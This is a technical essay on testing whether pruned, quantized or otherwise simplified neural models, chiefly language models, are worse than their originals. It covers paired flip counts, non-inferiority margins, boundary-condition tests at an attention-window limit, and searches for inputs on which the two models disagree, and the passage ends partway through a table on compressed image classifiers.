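Simplifying a model by removing or rounding parts of its network usually changes many answers, some for the worse and some for the better, so testers have to work out whether more answers got worse than better. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired comparison to do this, running both models on the same items and comparing their scores item by item.

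Only the flips, the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, help to decide which model is more accurate. If the two models are equally accurate over the population, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as unfavourable to the simplified model as the observed one.

Suppose a suite has 10,000 items, and simplifying a model changes 530 of its answers from right to wrong and 470 from wrong to right. The simplified model's accuracy is then 0.6 percentage points lower. A fair coin gives at least 530 heads in 1,000 tosses about 3% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.03, below the customary threshold of 0.05.

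A tester comparing only the two overall scores would probably miss this loss. For two models near 50% accuracy on separate, independent samples of 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation) is 0.71 points, so a gap of 0.6 points is unremarkable (p ≈ 0.20). When both models answer the same items, most of that variation cancels because an unusually hard item is hard for both. The standard error is then √(0.1/10,000), or 0.32 points, where 0.1 is the flip rate.

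The statistician Quinn McNemar introduced this kind of test in 1947. His version counts a large difference in either direction, which would double the p-value in the example to about 0.06. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they want to detect only losses. Testers should choose between the two versions before they see the results, since in this example the choice determines whether the loss counts as significant.

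In one of their experiments, Kübler and colleagues took Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and switched its KV cache and attention from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. They ran both versions on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total:

| | Simplified model right | Simplified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Original wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

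Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 points before rounding. In the simplified model, 1,241 answers flipped from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. This gives a p-value of 0.0000169, so chance is a very poor explanation. Most of the loss came from MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy fell by two points, and MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic knowledge, where it fell by 0.7 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 25 answers flipped each way.

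### Flips without any simplification

Dutta and colleagues argued in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) that accuracy can hide the effects of compression, because quantized models scored within two points of their originals while many individual answers changed. They proposed the flip rate to measure these changes and treated 5% or more as significant.

But Kübler and colleagues found that changes that are lossless in theory also cause flips. When they reran the original Llama model with the same command, 1.3% of the items flipped. Using one graphics processor instead of eight flipped 2.4%, and older hardware or different software flipped 2.7% to 2.8%. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and a model's answer can depend on which other requests the software processes at the same time. All but three of the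 331 flips in the repeat run were on MATH, presumably because the model writes out long solutions there and one changed word can alter everything after it. In all these runs, the flips went about equally in both directions.

The direction of the flips matters too. An 8-bit version of the same Llama model had a flip rate of 8.7%, almost the same as the 9.0% for the version with the 8-bit cache. In the 8-bit version, 1,095 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right, so there was no sign that overall accuracy had dropped. Dutta's threshold would have flagged both versions.

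Still, the 1,095 lost answers could matter even if the split is balanced. They might be scattered at random, or they might include a systematic loss on one kind of question, offset by gains elsewhere. The totals don't show which, and someone who relied on those particular answers would have reason to care about the flip rate.

A significant loss of accuracy also doesn't show what caused it. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller in spot checks with different software, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the program that ran the tests.

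### How many items a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a loss of a given size. Let p now stand for the flip rate, d for the true loss in accuracy, and N for the number of items. When the models are equally accurate, the observed loss has a standard error of √(p/N). A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a loss when the observed figure exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To get over that line 80% of the time, the true loss has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above it:

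d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(p/N)

N = 6.18p/d²

At a flip rate of 10%, a test needs about 6,200 items to detect a loss of one point and about 25,000 to detect half a point, because halving the loss quadruples the number of items needed. A higher flip rate also raises the number, because flips in both directions add noise. When Kübler and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B an 8-bit cache, only 4.2% of the items flipped, which is why they could detect a loss of only 0.29 points. They also had some luck, since with their 20,282 items, a true loss of that size would produce a significant result a little less than two times in three.

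By this formula, detecting a loss that affects only a few inputs can take a very large test, unless the test targets those inputs. Suppose a simplified model loses 30 points of accuracy on 0.5% of inputs and nothing elsewhere. The average loss is 0.15 points, and at a flip rate of 10%, detecting it takes about 275,000 items, of which roughly 1,400 would be affected inputs. If the testers suspected the loss and sampled only the affected inputs, with a flip rate of 40% among them, they would need 6.18 × 0.4/0.3², or about 30 items.

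That figure is rough, because the formula replaces the coin-toss distribution with a smooth curve, which works poorly for so few items. With 30 items, testers would expect about 12 flips, and at least 10 would have to go against the simplified model for the result to be significant. An exact binomial calculation also gives a power of about 80% in this case, but for other small samples the two methods can give noticeably different results. Even if the true number were 50, testers would need far fewer items, provided they know which slice to sample.

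Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to save work, by leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers and dropped the items whose score never changed. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 89% of the flips that the 8-bit cache caused.

Dropping items that the original model always answers correctly is sensible for catching losses that resemble random noise. But it could be harmful for a change such as sliding-window attention, because a systematic loss shows up most clearly on those items. For example, the original may always correctly answer a question about a name at the start of a long document. The procedure would then drop that question, even though a model that can no longer access the name will fail it.

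### Finding no loss and ruling one out

Suppose a simplified model gets 515 unfavourable and 485 favourable flips out of 10,000 items. The observed loss is 0.3 points, and the p-value is about 0.18. A report might describe this as "no significant degradation", which is true but uninformative, because a test with too few items will usually give the same result. With 12 unfavourable and 8 favourable flips out of 200 items, the observed loss would be two points, but the p-value would be 0.25, so the loss would still not be significant.

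An upper bound on the loss is more useful. The one-sided 95% bound is approximately the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors. For the larger test this is 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.32, or about 0.8 points, and for the smaller test it is about 5.7 points. The larger test therefore supports the claim that the average loss is less than one point, but not that it is less than half a point, and the smaller test supports neither claim.

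The same calculation can be applied to published results. Kübler and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with an 8-bit cache and found a loss of 0.16 points with a p-value of 0.39. They call this result effectively lossless. These figures imply a standard error of a little over half a point and an upper bound of about 1.1 points. The result is therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a loss larger than the 0.79 points they had clearly detected in Llama.

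Medical researchers use a formal method called non-inferiority testing to check whether a new treatment, which might be cheaper or easier to take than the standard one, is unacceptably worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a test that reverses the usual starting assumption. Researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least a margin M, which they fix in advance. They can reject that assumption only if the upper bound of the confidence interval for how much worse it is lies below M. A small trial gives a wide interval, so it tends to fail this test, whereas an ordinary test for a difference would tend to find no significant difference.

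The FDA conventionally allows a 2.5% chance of a false claim instead of 5%. Using that standard would replace 1.645 with 1.96 and raise the upper bound in the larger example from about 0.8 points to 0.9, which is still below one point.

One of the FDA's examples shows that a treatment can be measurably worse and still non-inferior. Similarly, the 8-bit cache in Llama-3.1 8B causes a highly statistically significant loss, with an upper bound of about 1.1 points. It would therefore meet a non-inferiority margin of two points but not a margin of one. A developer deciding whether to use the smaller cache needs to know that the loss is less than two points as well as that it is significant.

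A weakness of non-inferiority testing is that an insensitive test makes any two treatments look alike. If neither drug worked in the trial, perhaps because the patients didn't take them, the difference between the drugs would be small and meaningless. The FDA calls the ability to show a difference *assay sensitivity*. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) points out that superiority tests don't have this problem, since a lack of sensitivity doesn't make a false claim of superiority more likely.

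A benchmark is poor at detecting lost capabilities if the original model scores close to chance. Llama-3.1 8B scores 28.6% on GPQA, where each question has four options. If a simplified version lost everything the benchmark measures and guessed at random, its score would fall by less than four points.

According to the European draft, a three-way trial with a placebo group is the best design scientifically, but it is often hard to justify because some patients would go without an effective treatment. Developers don't have this problem and can add a model they know is damaged. Kübler and colleagues did this by limiting gpt-oss-20b to 32,000 tokens of text instead of 128,000. Its score fell by seven points, so their suite could detect at least that kind of damage.

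### Choosing the margin

In drug trials, the largest defensible margin for how much worse a new treatment can be is the standard treatment's entire benefit over a placebo. The FDA normally expects a smaller margin, so that the new treatment keeps an adequate share of that benefit. The equivalent for a benchmark is the original model's lead over guessing. For GPT-2 Small on HellaSwag, that lead is about 4.6 points, so a model that only guesses would pass with a margin of five points. Preserving at least half of the lead would require a margin of no more than about 2.3 points.

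Statistics can't determine how much of the lead is worth keeping. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the 2025 draft is meant to replace, requires both a clinical and a statistical justification and states that no single rule covers every situation. The acceptable loss for a model also depends on the situation. A one-point loss in accuracy raises the number of errors by 2% if the original model is right half the time, but doubles it if the original is right 99% of the time. Doubling the errors may be intolerable in a system that checks drug interactions.

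Establishing non-inferiority with a stricter margin takes more test items. If the true loss is zero, the formula for N gives the approximate number when the margin replaces d. At a 10% flip rate, a margin of one point requires about 6,200 items and a margin of half a point about 25,000. If the true loss is 0.3 points, a half-point margin leaves a gap of only 0.2 points, and the test needs about 155,000 items.

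Evaluators have to set the margin, the largest drop in score they will tolerate, before they see the results. Otherwise, they could see an upper bound of 0.8 points on the drop and then choose a margin of one point so that the simplified model passes.

A simplified model can also suffer severe losses in some abilities while its average score stays within the margin. If the margin is one percentage point, the model could turn correct answers into wrong ones on nearly 1% of all inputs, and on more if it improves elsewhere. Developers who care about a particular ability need a separate margin for it.

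### Several benchmarks at once

Testing many benchmarks separately makes false alarms more likely. If two models are equally accurate, testing them on six benchmarks at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one apparent loss. The 8-bit version of Llama that showed no overall loss had 424 unfavourable and 377 favourable flips on MATH. That difference has a p-value of about 0.05 on its own, but MATH was the worst result of the six benchmarks.

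Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all benchmarks and treats them as one large set. It is the most powerful of the three when a change does similar damage everywhere.
- The *max drop test* takes the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss and uses simulated coin tosses to find how often the worst of several benchmarks would look that bad by chance. It works best when only one benchmark suffers.
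- *Fisher's method* combines the separate p-values into one and falls between the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it usually stayed lower in their simulations.

The methods can disagree. For a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, but the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave 0.01. The main reason was GPQA, where 17 flips went against the simplified model and only 4 went in its favour. GPQA makes up less than 5% of the items, so it has little effect on the pooled result. The GPQA result may reflect a real loss on hard science questions, or it may be luck, since the researchers compared more than a dozen models and ran three tests on each. The way to find out would be to test both models on new questions of the same kind.

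Pooling also lets gains on some benchmarks hide losses on others. A pruned and retrained version of the base Llama-3.1 8B model fell from 19.0% to 12.7% on MATH but rose from 38.5% to 46.6% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Its overall loss of 2.6 points understates the drop on MATH and obscures the gain on MuSR.

To support a claim of non-inferiority on every benchmark, a model must meet the margin set for each one. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure blocks the claim. However, it does require larger tests, so that a satisfactory model is unlikely to fail one by chance. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent benchmarks, it will pass all six only about 26% of the time.

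### What the items represent

All of these calculations assume that the items are independent random draws, which benchmark items seldom are. Authors often write many items from one template, and a model that fails one tends to fail the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 items provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate.

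Repeated runs don't add items either. The 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has only 30 problems. If testers ran each one ten times and counted the runs as 300 separate items, they could make the p-value as small as they liked by adding more runs. Kübler and colleagues instead average each item's score over the runs. They then compare the total difference between the models with the differences they get by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item.

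This method also works on tests that give partial credit. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it gave a p-value of 0.00001 for the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B. Converting the same scores to passes and fails raised the p-value to 0.042.

Even when items are independent, the bounds apply only to the population the items came from, and for many benchmarks nobody can say exactly what that population is. If an author collects 1,000 interesting exam questions, they aren't a random sample of any defined population. The bound then applies to a hypothetical population of similar questions, and extending it to actual use requires a separate argument that the two are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot user messages. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to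 the real messages. This is partly by design, since most users don't make harmful requests.

Developers who already serve the original model can avoid much of this difficulty by sampling its users' requests, if they have permission to use them and a way to score the answers. With 5,000 requests drawn at random from one month and a flip rate of 10%, the 95% upper bound on the loss across all of that month's requests is about 0.7 points above the observed loss.

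## How boundary-condition tests are designed

A boundary-condition test, a method taken from software testing, places its items at or near the value where a change should start to matter. For example, a developer who has just limited a model's attention to 4,096 tokens needs requests in which a fact lies 5,000 tokens before the question about it. A large random sample of user requests may contain hardly any of these.

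### Partitions and boundaries in ordinary software

Equivalence partitioning divides the possible inputs into groups that a program should handle in the same way, then tests at least one input from each group. *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria* (Pachl and Zaks, 1993) gives a general definition in which the tester chooses a collection of groups, and a test set is adequate if it contains a member of every nonempty group. The groups can come from the program's specification or from its code. For example, if each group consists of the inputs that run a particular statement, an adequate test set runs every statement that any available test can run.

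Partitioning relies on uniformity, the assumption that a program that passes one test in a group would pass every test in that group. Boundary-value analysis adds tests at the edges of the groups, where programmers often make mistakes. Suppose a program should accept everyone aged 18 or over, but the programmer wrote "over 18". Tests at ages 10 and 30 pass, and only a test at 18 exposes the fault. Testers usually choose values just below, at and just above the edge, which here are 17, 18 and 19.

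Boundary-condition tests are designed to find faults and don't measure how often they occur. *Quantitative Analysis of Domain Testing Effectiveness* (Koneru, 2001) contrasts debug testing, which selects the cases most likely to fail, with operational testing, which selects cases as often as they would occur in use. A simplified model that does much worse on boundary items may therefore do only slightly worse on average in use.

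Training determines most of what a neural network does, so the original model has few boundaries that are visible in its code. Simplifying the model often adds one, such as the size of an attention window. A programmer sets that size, so a tester can try inputs just inside and just outside the window, as they would with an age limit in ordinary software.

### From the changed part to a test

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that nobody can infer from the original's test record where a compressed model's errors will fall. It therefore calls for new tests across the whole range of uses for which the original was validated. Knowing what the changed part did helps a tester decide where in that range to put the most items:

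| Change | Variable to vary | Where a loss should begin |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention | Distance between a fact and the question about it | At the window size, which is in the code |
| Linear attention | Number of separate facts the model must keep | When the facts no longer fit in the running summary |
| Fixed divisor in place of LayerNorm | Scale of the activations | Outside the range measured on the retraining text |
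| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Gap between the original's two highest logits | No sharp edge, but small gaps should flip first |

The predictions differ in precision. In a simple form of linear attention, the summary stores each value under its key and can recall it without interference only if the keys are at right angles to one another. If each key has 64 entries, at most 64 keys can be at right angles, so a 65th must interfere with at least one of them. Trained models don't keep their keys exactly at right angles, so recall may start to worsen well before 65 facts.

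The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down what the changed part did in the original model.
2. Work out which inputs should suffer from the change, and at what value of which variable.
3. Build items that differ in that variable and in as little else as possible.
4. Run both models on items below, at and above the predicted value, with control items far below it.
5. Compare the two models' answers item by item.
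6. If a loss appears, test more values around the place where it begins.
7. Confirm the result on fresh items that played no part in choosing where to look.

### An example with a 4,096-token window

Suppose a developer gives each of a model's ten attention layers a 4,096-token window. Each token can then use itself and the 4,095 tokens before it, so each layer can carry information forward by at most 4,095 tokens. These distances add up across the ten layers, so a fact can influence an answer at most 40,950 tokens later. The tester has to check the code, because some software doesn't count the current token as part of the window, which raises the limits to 4,096 and 40,960.

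Each test item is a text of 45,000 tokens. One sentence gives the colour of a parcel, and the text ends with a question about that colour. The filler text never mentions the parcel. The tester uses 20 colour words, each a single token, and measures the distance from the colour word to the last token of the question, where the model computes its answer. Every text has the same length, so text length alone cannot explain a loss of capability at a distance of 20,000 tokens.

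| Distance in tokens | Fewest layers that can carry the colour to the answer | Prediction for the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (control) | 1 | No loss |
| 4,000 | 1 | No loss |
| 4,095 | 1 | No loss |
| 4,096 | 2 | Loss possible |
| 4,200 | 2 | Loss possible |
| 20,000 | 5 | Loss possible |
| 40,950 | 10 | Loss possible |
| 40,951 | No path | Answer cannot depend on the colour |
| 43,000 | No path | Answer cannot depend on the colour |

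Between 4,096 and 40,950, the arithmetic shows only that a path exists. To use it, the model has to copy the colour into the vectors of tokens in between. It processes those tokens before it reaches the question, so it would have to carry the colour, along with anything else that might matter, before anything indicates which information will be needed. This is a good reason to expect losses soon after 4,096, but their size has to be measured.

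Beyond 40,950, the outcome is certain, so these items check the test itself. The tester can put each of the 20 colours into an otherwise identical text. If the model always picks its most probable answer, it must give the same answer all 20 times, apart from any tiny rounding differences in the software, so it can be right at most once. A score above 5% would mean that the text reveals the colour somewhere else, or that one of the layers still has full attention.

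Control items at short distances help show how much of the damage depends on distance. Suppose the original model scores 98% at a distance of 500 and 90% at 20,000, while the simplified model scores 95% and 60%. The simplified model scores 3 points lower than the original at the short distance and 30 points lower at the long one. The window therefore seems to account for about 27 of those 30 points, and the other 3 may come from retraining or some other part of the conversion.

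If both models had scored 60% at a distance of 20,000, the drop would not be evidence against the simplification, because the original's score drops too. The tester should still check whether individual answers changed between the models. If the original scores only about 5%, no better than guessing, the items are useless.

Another control for quantized models is to add random noise to the original weights. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) includes code that measures the average squared error from rounding the weights, then adds noise of the same size to the originals. If the noisy model does as badly on the boundary items as the quantized one, the amount of error is enough to explain the loss. If it does better, the pattern of the rounding errors also matters.

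### Finding where a loss begins

If the simplified model passes at 4,096 tokens and fails at 20,000, a tester can use bisection to look for the length at which the loss begins. The tester tries the midpoint, keeps the half with a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeats. Fourteen steps narrow the interval to a single token.

Bisection assumes that the loss is monotonic, meaning that once the model starts to fail, it fails at every greater distance. Suppose the model instead fails between 6,000 and 9,000 tokens, recovers, and fails again from 16,000 onwards. The model passes at the first midpoint, 12,048, so the search moves to the upper half and ends near 16,000 without testing any distance between 6,000 and 9,000.

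Heavier quantization does not always cause greater losses in capability. *DeepHunter* (2018) tested image classifiers after reducing the precision of different shares of their weights. It found some evidence that models with a larger share of reduced-precision weights sometimes made fewer errors, perhaps because the rounding errors cancelled out. Bisection could therefore mislead a tester looking for the lowest safe precision.

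Chance variation can cause errors even when the loss is monotonic. If each of the 14 decisions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 51%. It is safer to test evenly spaced distances over the whole range first, then add more around every change. Tests spaced 2,000 tokens apart will catch any failing stretch at least 2,000 tokens wide but can miss narrower ones.

Testing many distances makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many benchmarks does. The last step of the procedure therefore retests the distance that looked worst, using items with new filler and new facts. The number of items needed depends on the size of the loss and the flip rate, as in any paired comparison.

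### Several factors at once

A loss may depend on more than distance. The model might retrieve the parcel's colour from 20,000 tokens back in English prose but fail in Welsh, or when the text also describes ten other parcels. Koneru attributes the destruction of a French weather satellite partly to a valid combination of inputs that nobody had tested.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Pachl and Zaks give the example of a text editor's string-replacement command, whose five parameters have 2, 2, 6, 6 and 2 values. Trying every combination takes 288 tests, while trying every value at least once takes only six. They suggest combining values where the tester suspects that the values interact, and otherwise covering each parameter separately.

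For a simplified language model, the factors might be distance, language, type of text, number of competing facts, answer format and the number of requests that the software handles at once. With five levels each, they have 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels of every two factors, and here it takes only 25 tests. To construct them, number the levels from 0 to 4 and let a and b each run from 0 to 4. Then set the six factors to

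a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The levels of any two factors determine a and b, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test.

For any three factors, the 25 tests cover only 25 of the 125 possible combinations of levels. For example, the level of the third factor is always the remainder when the sum of the first two is divided by 5, so the levels 1, 1 and 2 occur together but 1, 1 and 3 never do. If a loss occurs only with one particular combination of three levels, the design has a one in five chance of including it. A similar design with 125 tests covers every combination of three levels.

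Each of these tests is a condition and needs several items, because one answer could be luck. With 30 items per condition, the 25 conditions take 750 items. Each level then appears in 150 items, but each pair of levels appears in only 30, so the design is better at detecting a loss on all Welsh texts than a loss confined to Welsh texts at 20,000 tokens.

In ordinary software, testing small combinations of factors works well. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, examined faults in several kinds of programs in the early 2000s and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them, and that none needed more than six. But this may not carry over to neural networks. A program usually fails because a few explicit conditions make it run faulty code. In a network, many factors each shift the activations slightly, and a failure may occur only when enough of those shifts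 add up. A program's inputs and settings are also usually documented, whereas nobody has a complete list of the factors that affect a network. Failures caused by a limited attention window are more like those in ordinary software, since distance alone can put a fact out of reach.

If pairwise testing finds no loss, it rules out large, consistent losses that one or two of the chosen levels cause by themselves. It provides little evidence about losses that require a combination of three factors, and none about factors the tester left out or levels between the chosen ones.

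### Automated search for disagreements

Testers can also use a program to search for inputs on which the original and simplified models give different answers. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compared a 32-bit network that recognizes handwritten digits with a 16-bit version. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. The search program then altered test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on the network's input scale. For 70% of the images it tried, it found an altered version on which the networks disagreed. Random changes produced no disagreements in the same number of attempts.

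Both results are correct. Agreement on 10,000 random images limits the disagreement rate on images of that kind to about 0.03%, by the rule of three. The search found disagreements close to most of those images, although a random sample of ordinary digits would almost never contain one.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches near decision boundaries, where a small change in the image changes the model's answer. The original and quantized models have nearly the same boundaries, so they mostly disagree on images that fall in the narrow gaps between the two boundaries. The program starts from a seed image on which the models agree and makes 1,000 slightly altered copies. It favours copies for which a model's two highest logits are close together, mixes their pixels, adds random changes and repeats. If it finds no disagreement within its time limit, it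 returns "failed".

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, object that closeness to a boundary doesn't measure the difference between the two models. Their program, DFLARE, scores an altered image x by

H(x) = |p − p′| / 0.001 + O(x),

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities for their top answers, and O(x) is 1 if the pair of outputs is unlike any seen so far and 0 otherwise. DFLARE adds noise or blur or changes random pixels, and keeps the altered image if its score is at least as high as the best one so far.

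DFLARE was tested on 21 pairs of image classifiers, each consisting of an original model and a version compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation (training a smaller network to imitate a larger one). From each of 500 seeds per pair, it found an input that the two models classified differently, after 25 attempts on average. For three of the pairs, disagreements were also counted on the ordinary test images, and the highest rate was 0.62%.

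The number of attempts DFLARE needs to find a disagreement is also informative. Tian and colleagues pruned a different layer in each of 13 copies of a network. All 13 scored between 86.24% and 86.37%, compared with 86.34% for the original, but disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the output than when it was near the input. The team recommends choosing the models whose disagreements are hardest to find. In support, they found that DFLARE needed fewer attempts as they randomly altered more of a network's weights, from 10% to 50%. Pruning changes weights less randomly, so the ranking of pruned models is suggestive rather than proven.

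### What a disagreement means

*Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) separates disagreements between the original and compressed models into three cases: only the original is right, only the compressed model is right, or the two give different wrong answers. Only the first is capability degradation. A search can also produce an image so distorted that its correct label no longer matters to anyone.

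Converting a model to another format can also cause disagreements, even without simplification. When Xie and colleagues converted three networks to Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices, without quantizing them, DiffChaser still found disagreements for 85% to 100% of the seeds. A fair comparison would include the same search on the original and an unsimplified conversion of it, to give a baseline for disagreements, just as repeated runs of the original give a baseline for flips.

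Adversarial images, which attackers alter to fool a particular model, are a poor substitute for this search. Tian and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than 19 of 10,000 such images aimed at an original network made its compressed version disagree with it. Most of the images fooled both models or neither.

A search that finds no disagreements may only mean that the program searched badly. On the small digit recognizer LeNet-1, Xie and colleagues gave each program two minutes per seed. TensorFuzz found no disagreements from any of the 100 seeds in any of three quantized versions, while DiffChaser succeeded with 92% to 100% of them. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, DiffChaser succeeded with only 12% to 21% of the seeds, while DFLARE succeeded with all of them. *DiverGet* (2022) also reports finding more disagreements than DiffChaser. In each case, researchers were comparing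 their own program with a competitor's, so the size of the advantage may not hold elsewhere, but the disagreements that the weaker program missed were real.

A claim that a search found nothing should specify the search. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a definition for language models trained to imitate other models. Two models are indistinguishable if no searcher in a stated class, using at most q queries and an amount of computation t on a stated distribution of prompts, can tell their outputs apart with an advantage greater than ε. In the paper's experiments with Qwen and Llama models, imitation training made the models harder to tell apart, but it was still possible. Under this definition, if one program's search fails, the result applies only to that program with the budget and starting points it used, and extending it to every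 searcher in the class requires further argument.

Searching for disagreements is harder with language models than with image models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. *Model-diff* (2024) instead samples texts from a space too large to enumerate and counts how many produce a given difference between the two models' losses. Sampling gives a better idea of how common differences are, but it can miss a rare failure that a targeted search would find.

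It might help to start with questions on which the original model's two best answers have nearly equal logits. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed only the code for 8-bit arithmetic in a language model's software, and the model's top answer changed mostly on questions like these. But the paper's own tests of programs that convert whole models found that this pattern holds only if the conversion preserves accuracy. A search confined to close calls could therefore miss the worst damage. For example, the original may be certain of an answer that depends on a fact outside the simplified model's attention window.

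### Metamorphic tests

Many long texts have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model's output is right. Testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking relations between outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way". For example, if one text is a paraphrase of another, the model should give the same answer to both. When GPT-4 was tested on whether one sentence followed from another, it gave different answers to a text and its paraphrase, so at least one answer had to be wrong.

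Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. Most of the others came from flaws in the method. For instance, replacing a word with a supposed synonym can change a sentence's meaning.

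Comparing the simplified model with the original removes some of these false alarms. If both models violate a relation, the altered text may be faulty, or the original may already have had the weakness. A tester looking for degradation can focus on relations that only the simplified model violates.

Several relations in the collection suit the window example. One requires the answer to stay the same after the tester adds irrelevant sentences to the text. The tester can add more and more of them between the parcel's colour and the question until the colour falls outside the window, without writing new questions.

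However, a relation that requires the same answer can miss a complete loss. If the model already cannot access the colour, it may answer "blue" both before and after the tester adds the extra sentences, and so pass whatever the real colour is. Relations that require a different answer detect this loss. If the tester changes "green" to "red" in the text, the answer must change too, and a model that cannot access the word will fail. Cho and colleagues' collection contains both kinds of relation.

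*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) uses such relations to compare models of computer code with smaller models trained to imitate them. Under adversarial attacks, the smaller models' performance fell by up to 285% more than the larger models' did, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores had not shown. But compression doesn't always make a model more fragile. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested quantized code models with up to 33 billion parameters and found that they usually withstood more attacks on their prompts than the originals did.

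If neither model violates a relation, their answers are consistent in that respect on the texts tested, but they could still be consistently wrong. Testers have also tried such relations on only a limited set of tasks and programming languages, according to *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers.

### Coverage measures

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. A statement that no test has run could contain any fault, so low coverage is a useful warning. Researchers have tried to apply this idea to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above some threshold. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) traces this measure to a program called DeepXplore. Some later measures divide each neuron's usual range of values into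 sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count the neurons that the tests push outside that range.

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. Most inputs pass through every layer of a network, so there are few unused branches to find. Covering each neuron separately also doesn't test combinations of neurons. A set of short texts could activate every neuron in a model with a 4,096-token window without testing what happens at 4,097 tokens. The window determines which tokens can exchange information, and a count of active neurons doesn't measure that.

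Xie and colleagues provide some evidence that coverage is a poor guide to finding disagreements. In their comparison, DeepXplore, which has access to the network's weights, found a disagreement from at most 21% of the seeds. TensorFuzz, which searches for inputs that put the network into a new state, found one from at most 40%. DiffChaser, which doesn't use a coverage measure, found one from at least 82%. However, they had to adapt TensorFuzz to their software, and parts of DeepXplore's method other than coverage may also have affected its results.

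Some evidence also favours coverage. *DeepHunter* used it to generate tests for image classifiers and suggests that tests with unusual neuron values may be better at exposing errors in quantized versions. DFLARE's bonus for new outputs is a simple kind of coverage, and without it the success rate on LeNet-1 fell from 100% to 41%. Coverage seems more useful for deciding what to try next than for deciding when to stop, because a suite with full neuron coverage and no failures shows only that the two models did equally well on those inputs.

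Measuring how well the tests cover the changed part of the model is more promising. For GPT-2 without LayerNorm, a tester could record the standard deviation of the original model's activations wherever the simplified model uses a constant instead. If these standard deviations range from 2 to 4 on the test texts but reach 30 on users' texts, the suite leaves values between 4 and 30 untested.

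## Experiments that compare compressed language models with their originals

A boundary-condition test starts from a guess about where a loss will begin. Researchers who compare compressed models with their originals usually search more broadly. They prune or quantize a model, vary one condition, such as the language or the answer format, and look for cases where the two versions behave differently.

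### Image classifiers with a steady average

By the late 2010s, researchers knew that image classifiers could lose most of their weights and keep nearly all of their accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether the small loss in accuracy affected all kinds of image equally. They used a standard network, ResNet-50, and ImageNet, whose 50,000 test images fall into 1,000 classes. Results vary by chance from one training run to the next, so they trained 30 networks for each setting.

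They counted a class as affected if compression changed its accuracy, relative to the network's overall accuracy, by a statistically significant amount. They counted an image as affected if the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 originals.

| Version | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
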